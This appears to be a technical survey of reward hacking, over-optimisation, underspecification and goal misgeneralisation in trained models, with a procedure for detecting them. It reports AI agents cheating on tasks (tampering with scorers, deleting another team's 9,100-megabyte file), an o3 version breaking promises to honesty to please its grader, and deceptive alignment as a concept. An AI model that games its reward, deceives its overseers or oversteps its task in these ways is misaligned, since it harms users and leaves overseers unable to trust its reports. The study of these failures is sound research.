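The usual penalty for KL divergence from the reference model gives only limited protection against errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

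Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for one reward model and e^(−x) for another. A policy now raises the frequency of answers with errors above x to 1/x, and keeps all other answers in proportion. Each of these answers adds at least x to the score, so the average score rises by about 1 or more. The KL divergence that the policy pays for this is:

| x | Heavy-tailed, 1/x² | Light-tailed, e^(−x) |
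|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, the policy can achieve the same gain in score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model by very occasionally giving an answer that gets far too high a score. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then reach any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and quality no better than the reference model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit.

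Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, gave 16,000 texts from a chat model rewards that roughly followed a bell curve. A search for texts with undeservedly high rewards found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore probably have light-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

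Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, but milder failures remain. For example, a pass-or-fail checker gives a capped reward, but a model can still learn in training to use a word that always gets a pass.

### Which rewards can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under two rewards, such as a proxy and the true reward. The pair is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

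J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves one total and worsens the other. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
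| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is safe in the first row only because the robot follows a fixed plan. If the robot can choose at random, it can clean the attic on half of all days, which earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The pair is then hackable, because switching from the kitchen to the half-time attic plan raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

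Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite environment. If two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, either they rank the policies identically or at least one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same total. A policy's total is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so if two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other.

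Considering only a finite list of policies helps. For any reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is a second reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first, yet cannot be hacked. A designer choosing between five finished versions of a model has such a list, but gradient descent moves through a continuous range of policies. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible there. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either.

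The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find it. For example, a policy that solves climate change could make a dishwashing robot's proxy hackable, though the robot won't learn that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition that a designer can test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

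### Measuring over-optimisation with a "gold" reward model

*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 using GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

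The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

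The number α describes the early gain and β the later loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or n ≈ 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. Halving β doubles the gain at the peak and moves the peak to n ≈ 200 billion, more samples than any designer would draw. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

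Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, since independent bell-curve errors can't make that score fall. More labels helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't apply to the other.

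Methods such as direct preference optimisation have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### Evidence from newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts they saved 8,192 answers, then looked for the n that gave the highest average gold score.

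The gain at the peak grew in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, which assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only about 10%. The theory also implies that the KL limit should grow with ln M, so in best-of-n, n can grow roughly in proportion to M. The trend held when a third of the labels were flipped at random. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted saved answers and did not train a policy.

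Training can go wrong much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the first checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run on legal questions:

| Step (of 476) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

With 84 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, but accuracy also fell in a larger comparison. On 320 held-out examples, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence was small, so a designer who relied on it would have seen no sign of a problem.

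A larger language model doesn't seem to make a weak grader safer. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and again the share of new credits that the three judges rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

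### How often current models cheat

Finished models also differ greatly in how often they exploit a task's scoring. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

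The rates below for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's news report on the same test, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
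| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in a capable model, although the rates don't show which training choices reduced it. The rates also depend on the scenarios, so a model with a low rate may still exploit a kind of loophole that none of the 25 scenarios contains.

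Detecting cheating is hard as well. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a language model to monitor each run for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when they are used.

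### A test procedure

1. *Choose an independent measure before training, and keep it out of the reward.* It can be experts' grades, real outcomes or a judge from another model family. Some of the grading should ignore the training rubric, because a judge that follows the rubric shares its omissions. As with any choice between trained models, reserve a second set of prompts for the final decision.
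2. *Try best-of-n first, because it needs no training.* For example, save 1,000 answers to each of 200 prompts, let the reward pick winners for n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and grade only those 800 winners. If quality drops as n grows, the reward has a fault that training may also find.
3. *During training, plot both measures against the number of steps and the KL divergence.* In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers every 20 steps, on prompts unlike the training ones. The warning sign is one curve rising while the other falls, and not the size of the gap. With scorer A, the gap grew from 1.09 to 2.7 while quality improved. A fixed bias in one judge can't make the curves diverge, but a bias that both judges share can hide a decline.
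4. *Read the highest-scoring outputs.* *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a search for better prompts in which one change raised a score for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had produced explanations that copied the expected wording, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.
5. *Optimise hard on a small case.* Train a small model well past the planned stopping point and find out what it exploits. Repair the reward and repeat before starting the expensive run. Evolved programs and simulated creatures have found loopholes that their designers never considered, so a list of suspected faults is no substitute for this test.

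A single dip in the pass rate may be noise, because with 300 graded answers, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Grading the same prompts at every checkpoint makes real changes easier to see.

### What the remedies can do

*Early stopping* has the most direct support, since a gold score that rises and then falls has a peak to stop at. Finding that peak without expensive grading is difficult. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' score peaked. The training reward didn't show where to stop, because it peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. Early stopping doesn't help when a reward does harm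 from the start, as the legal one may have done.

The evidence for a *KL penalty* is weaker. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. For systems that act, Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and others, who showed that a penalty on changes in actions can be ineffective. Laidlaw's group proposes instead penalising changes in how often the system visits each state, which makes sense because one different turn can take a robot somewhere new.

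Using several reward models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If scorer A were replaced by the average of five scorers with independent errors, the share of each extra point that reflects quality would rise from 1/2 to 5/6. If all five made the same errors, it would stay at 1/2. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that some over-optimisation remained.

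*Fresh labels* let the designer retrain the reward model on the answers the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from four to eight. They derived this from their formula and did not test it, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

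New labels may correct the reward model only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update restored the reward model's agreement with an expert model's scores. When the reward model learned only from those scores, the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps every time. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much harder to over-optimise.

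## What the objective leaves undecided in the trained system

Even an objective that measures the goal perfectly doesn't determine how the trained system will behave. Many systems can get the same score in training, and the one training happens to produce may act differently from the others in situations the training data didn't cover.

### Equal scores, different systems

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person passes the disease to β people a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people then grows at a daily rate of

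β − 1/D.

Case counts from the first weeks determine this rate, but not β and D separately. These three pairs all give a rate of 0.2:

| Infectious period D | Infections per day β | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| 5 days | 0.4 | 15% |
| 20 days | 0.25 | 48% |

The peaks differ because growth stops when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/(βD), which is 91% for the first pair and 20% for the last. D'Amour and colleagues trained such a model on early infections, using squared loss and gradient descent, and the pair they got depended on the starting value of D. A different loss wouldn't have helped them choose between the pairs, but a medical estimate of the infectious period would have.

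A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Testing on more data from that source therefore can't reveal the problem. Underspecification differs from cases where using a shortcut lowers the loss. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis, so the lowest loss required using them. A second training run would probably have produced the same fault, whereas a second run of an underspecified procedure can produce a different one.

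To measure what the objective leaves undecided, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary and altered photographs.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
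| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A model's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on many more images, varied less between runs on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. The random seed also affected social biases. Among 100 language models trained to judge how similar two sentences are, test scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

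Later work suggests that increasing model size reduces some of this variation. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions diverged partway through training, then slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

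The problem persists when large models are fine-tuned, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same recipe for training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy differed more between seeds than it did after any change to the data or the recipe. Confirming the largest effect of such a change, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 runs of each version. A designer who compares two objectives with one run each may therefore mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between objectives.

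D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests* for behaviour that ordinary test data don't cover, and describe three kinds. For a spam filter, a designer could compare error rates on mail in different languages, test the filter on another person's mail, or change only the sender's name in a message and see whether the label changes. Running these tests on filters trained with different random seeds shows which properties the training procedure determines and which depend on the seed.

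### The right reward and the wrong goal

If the trained system takes actions, the same ambiguity can lead it to pursue the wrong goal competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the character still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

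The reward was specified correctly, but getting the coin and running to the right both earned 10 on every completed training level, so the reward could not favour either goal. Running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the goal people give a system is a poor proxy for what they intended.

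A system can also learn to pursue as an end something that was only a means to reward in training. In another game, a character earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the character still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

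Langosco and colleagues could not tell from the CoinRun failures alone whether the network had learned to run right or to run towards the tall wall at the end of the level, because both would look the same. Further experiments favoured running right as the explanation for the character's movements. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward had learned to rely on location, so even this small system had no single learned goal.

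Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the network to find it anywhere. Rarer exceptions may change the average reward too little to matter. If one level in 1,000 has its coin elsewhere, a policy that always runs right and misses that coin still averages 9.99 out of 10.

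*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the policy earned. In the example, the policy's regret is 10 on the exceptional level and zero on all the others, so most of the training would be on that level. With another method, in *CoinRun* (2023), the system continued learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about the rewards there, and learned to go for the coin.

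A designer who adds labelled exceptions has to know the right answer for each one, which is easy for coins but not for every task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether a human engineer would say it is. These predictions differ only on code that would fool the engineer, where the designer can't rely on the engineer's labels.

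### Whether a trained system pursues an objective

CoinRun shows what a network did, but researchers disagree about what happens inside such systems. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it doesn't search for anything, so the optimiser was the person who designed it. Most image classifiers don't search either, so they aren't optimisers by this definition.

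Training could nevertheless produce a network that does search, and its internal objective might differ from the training objective. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things and may decide not to have children. They use the analogy only to explain the idea and warn that it fails when examined closely.

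The greatest concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with an objective of its own does well in training only as a means to that objective. Such a system would behave well until it no longer needed to. The paper does not claim that this must happen, and it describes the conditions that produce internal optimisers as very poorly understood.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained system seeks. One common form of reinforcement learning changes the parameters by

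learning rate × (reward − average reward) × slope of ln π(action),

where π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The reward affects how the network changes, but it is not one of the network's inputs. If a mail program earns a reward after finding an unsubscribe link, the update strengthens whatever calculations led it to look for the link. They need not have included any thought of reward. On this view, a reward is a tool for building habits, and a designer should ask which habits each reward will strengthen.

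The two positions overlap more than this summary suggests. Both hold that a system can earn high reward without seeking reward, and Turner's doesn't rule out systems with goals. The main difference is in what to expect by default: a unified objective that guides a search, or many habits that particular situations set off. A third possibility is a system that models its grader and aims for the grader's approval. In simplified form, the three lead to different predictions:

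| New situation | An objective of its own (red things) | Strengthened habits | Seeking the grader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors are blue and other objects are red | It finds new routes to red objects | It repeats moves that worked in similar mazes, and may get stuck | It goes wherever it expects the grader to give a reward |
| It learns that the grader now rewards something else | No change, unless it is earning reward as a means to its objective | Little change until further training | It switches |
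| Nobody is scoring it | It continues towards red objects | It continues as before | Its behaviour is hard to predict |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the second row on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, describing what different parties prefer. They used documents because telling a model in its prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, as the model may recognise a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents didn't describe how any model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

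In early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, which made it unclear whom they were trying to satisfy, so both parties' preferences had to change together. The researchers checked the two-party method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three.

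They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
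| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The update formula can explain this, but habits that take no account of reward can't. If a model reasons about its grader before a successful attempt, the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else. Language models learn about graders and rewards from text before reinforcement learning starts, so such reasoning is already available to them.

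Højmark and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective. The result also doesn't show whether the model runs an internal search. The evidence comes from coding tasks, and the trend varied between them. To settle more of the dispute, researchers would need to find an objective represented inside a network, change it, and see whether the network's plans change to match. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind for graders: Anthropic reported that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

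### Effects on behaviour that the objective never mentioned

Training for one quality can change others, because the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compares five language models with versions trained to give warmer responses. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical and factual questions. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the users sounded sad. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed these problems.

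*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss in a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The researchers rewarded the model for mathematics, structured data, workplace tasks and multiple-choice questions, but not for answering in the user's language. In the extraction tests below, the model must give a short answer taken from a passage, and F1 measures the overlap between its words and the correct answer's.

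| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 48.7% | 84.8% |
| Extraction in English, F1 | 67.2 | 78.9 |
| Extraction in Indian languages, F1 | 36.5 | 17.2 |
| Answers in English on the Indian-language extraction test | 8.7% | 91.7% |

One possible reason for the drift is that some of the rewarded tasks accepted English names and computer-readable text. When the model wrote answers in both scripts to the same prompt, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. But the answers may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the script caused the drift.

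Much of the gain in mathematics may also come from formatting. The share of answers written in the box that the test expects rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The increase in boxing accounts for 95% of the gain. Some of the earlier unboxed answers may have been right, but nobody regraded them.

Adding the missing behaviour to the objective solved part of the problem. Raj and colleagues trained a second version from the same starting point, with additional Indian-language tasks and the reward

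task score + 0.3 × share of words in the right script − 0.3 × repetition.

Exact matches on the Indian-language extraction test rose from 12.9% in the first version to 32.0% in the second, and the mathematics score stayed about the same. But the second version scored 13 points lower than the first on a programming benchmark and 14 points lower on a test of general knowledge. On another test, the share of its answers in the right script fell from 95.1% before reinforcement learning to 84.6% after it, even though the reward now took script into account. The researchers changed several things at once and used one seed, so they can't tell which change caused which effect.

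When the second version was then trained with a judge that reads the whole answer, its F1 on the same extraction test fell from 50.4 to 17.7 in 20 steps. The judge received the short extracted answers but may have scored longer ones higher. Training can therefore remove a behaviour even when the scorer has access to the text that shows it.

Reward hacking can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic work by MacDiarmid and others, published in November 2025, as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Their own test also suggests this. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86.

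Anthropic's researchers found that rewording the training prompt could partly prevent this. In this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, researchers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable or even wanted. The model can then earn the reward without disobeying its instructions, so training does less to teach it to disregard what people want. Højmark and colleagues add that later work still found some undesirable effects with this method.

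### Data, starting point and reasons

The same reward can have different effects on different starting models. Raj and colleagues also trained their first version with the judge. Its extraction score started at 17.2 and, in one run, was 7.7 at step 40 and 22.8 at step 50. The second version started with a much higher score and lost most of it. The researchers then trained it to match the next-token predictions of its earlier version, without any task reward. This recovered most of the loss, bringing F1 back to 47.1.

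The mix of training prompts also affects how the model behaves. When Raj and colleagues used only Indian-language data, the model began answering English prompts in Indian scripts. They corrected this by making about 10% of the prompts English. Because the workplace tasks alternated between one request to a program and one reply, the second version usually made one request at a time, even when a test required several at once.

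Designers can train a model on the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. Many different rules fit a set of correct actions, just as running right fitted the CoinRun levels, and training on reasons may make the model more likely to learn some of those rules than others. But the model could learn to give good reasons without acting on them, so designers have to test its behaviour as well as its explanations.

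The evidence on other ways of teaching good behaviour is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before their later training. The choice of documents affected behaviour in situations close to the training data, but the effect faded as situations became less similar. In realistic chats and tasks, the two kinds of document led to similar results. Reinforcement learning on good behaviour may generalise more widely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI found that rewarding desirable traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour across many areas.

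Because the results are so mixed, a designer can't assume that a reason or habit learned in one setting will guide behaviour in another. One way to check is to leave whole kinds of situation out of training and test the system on them. A designer who explains honesty to a mail program using examples from customer complaints could test it on job applications and contract negotiations, with several seeds and no hint in the prompt that the answers are being graded.
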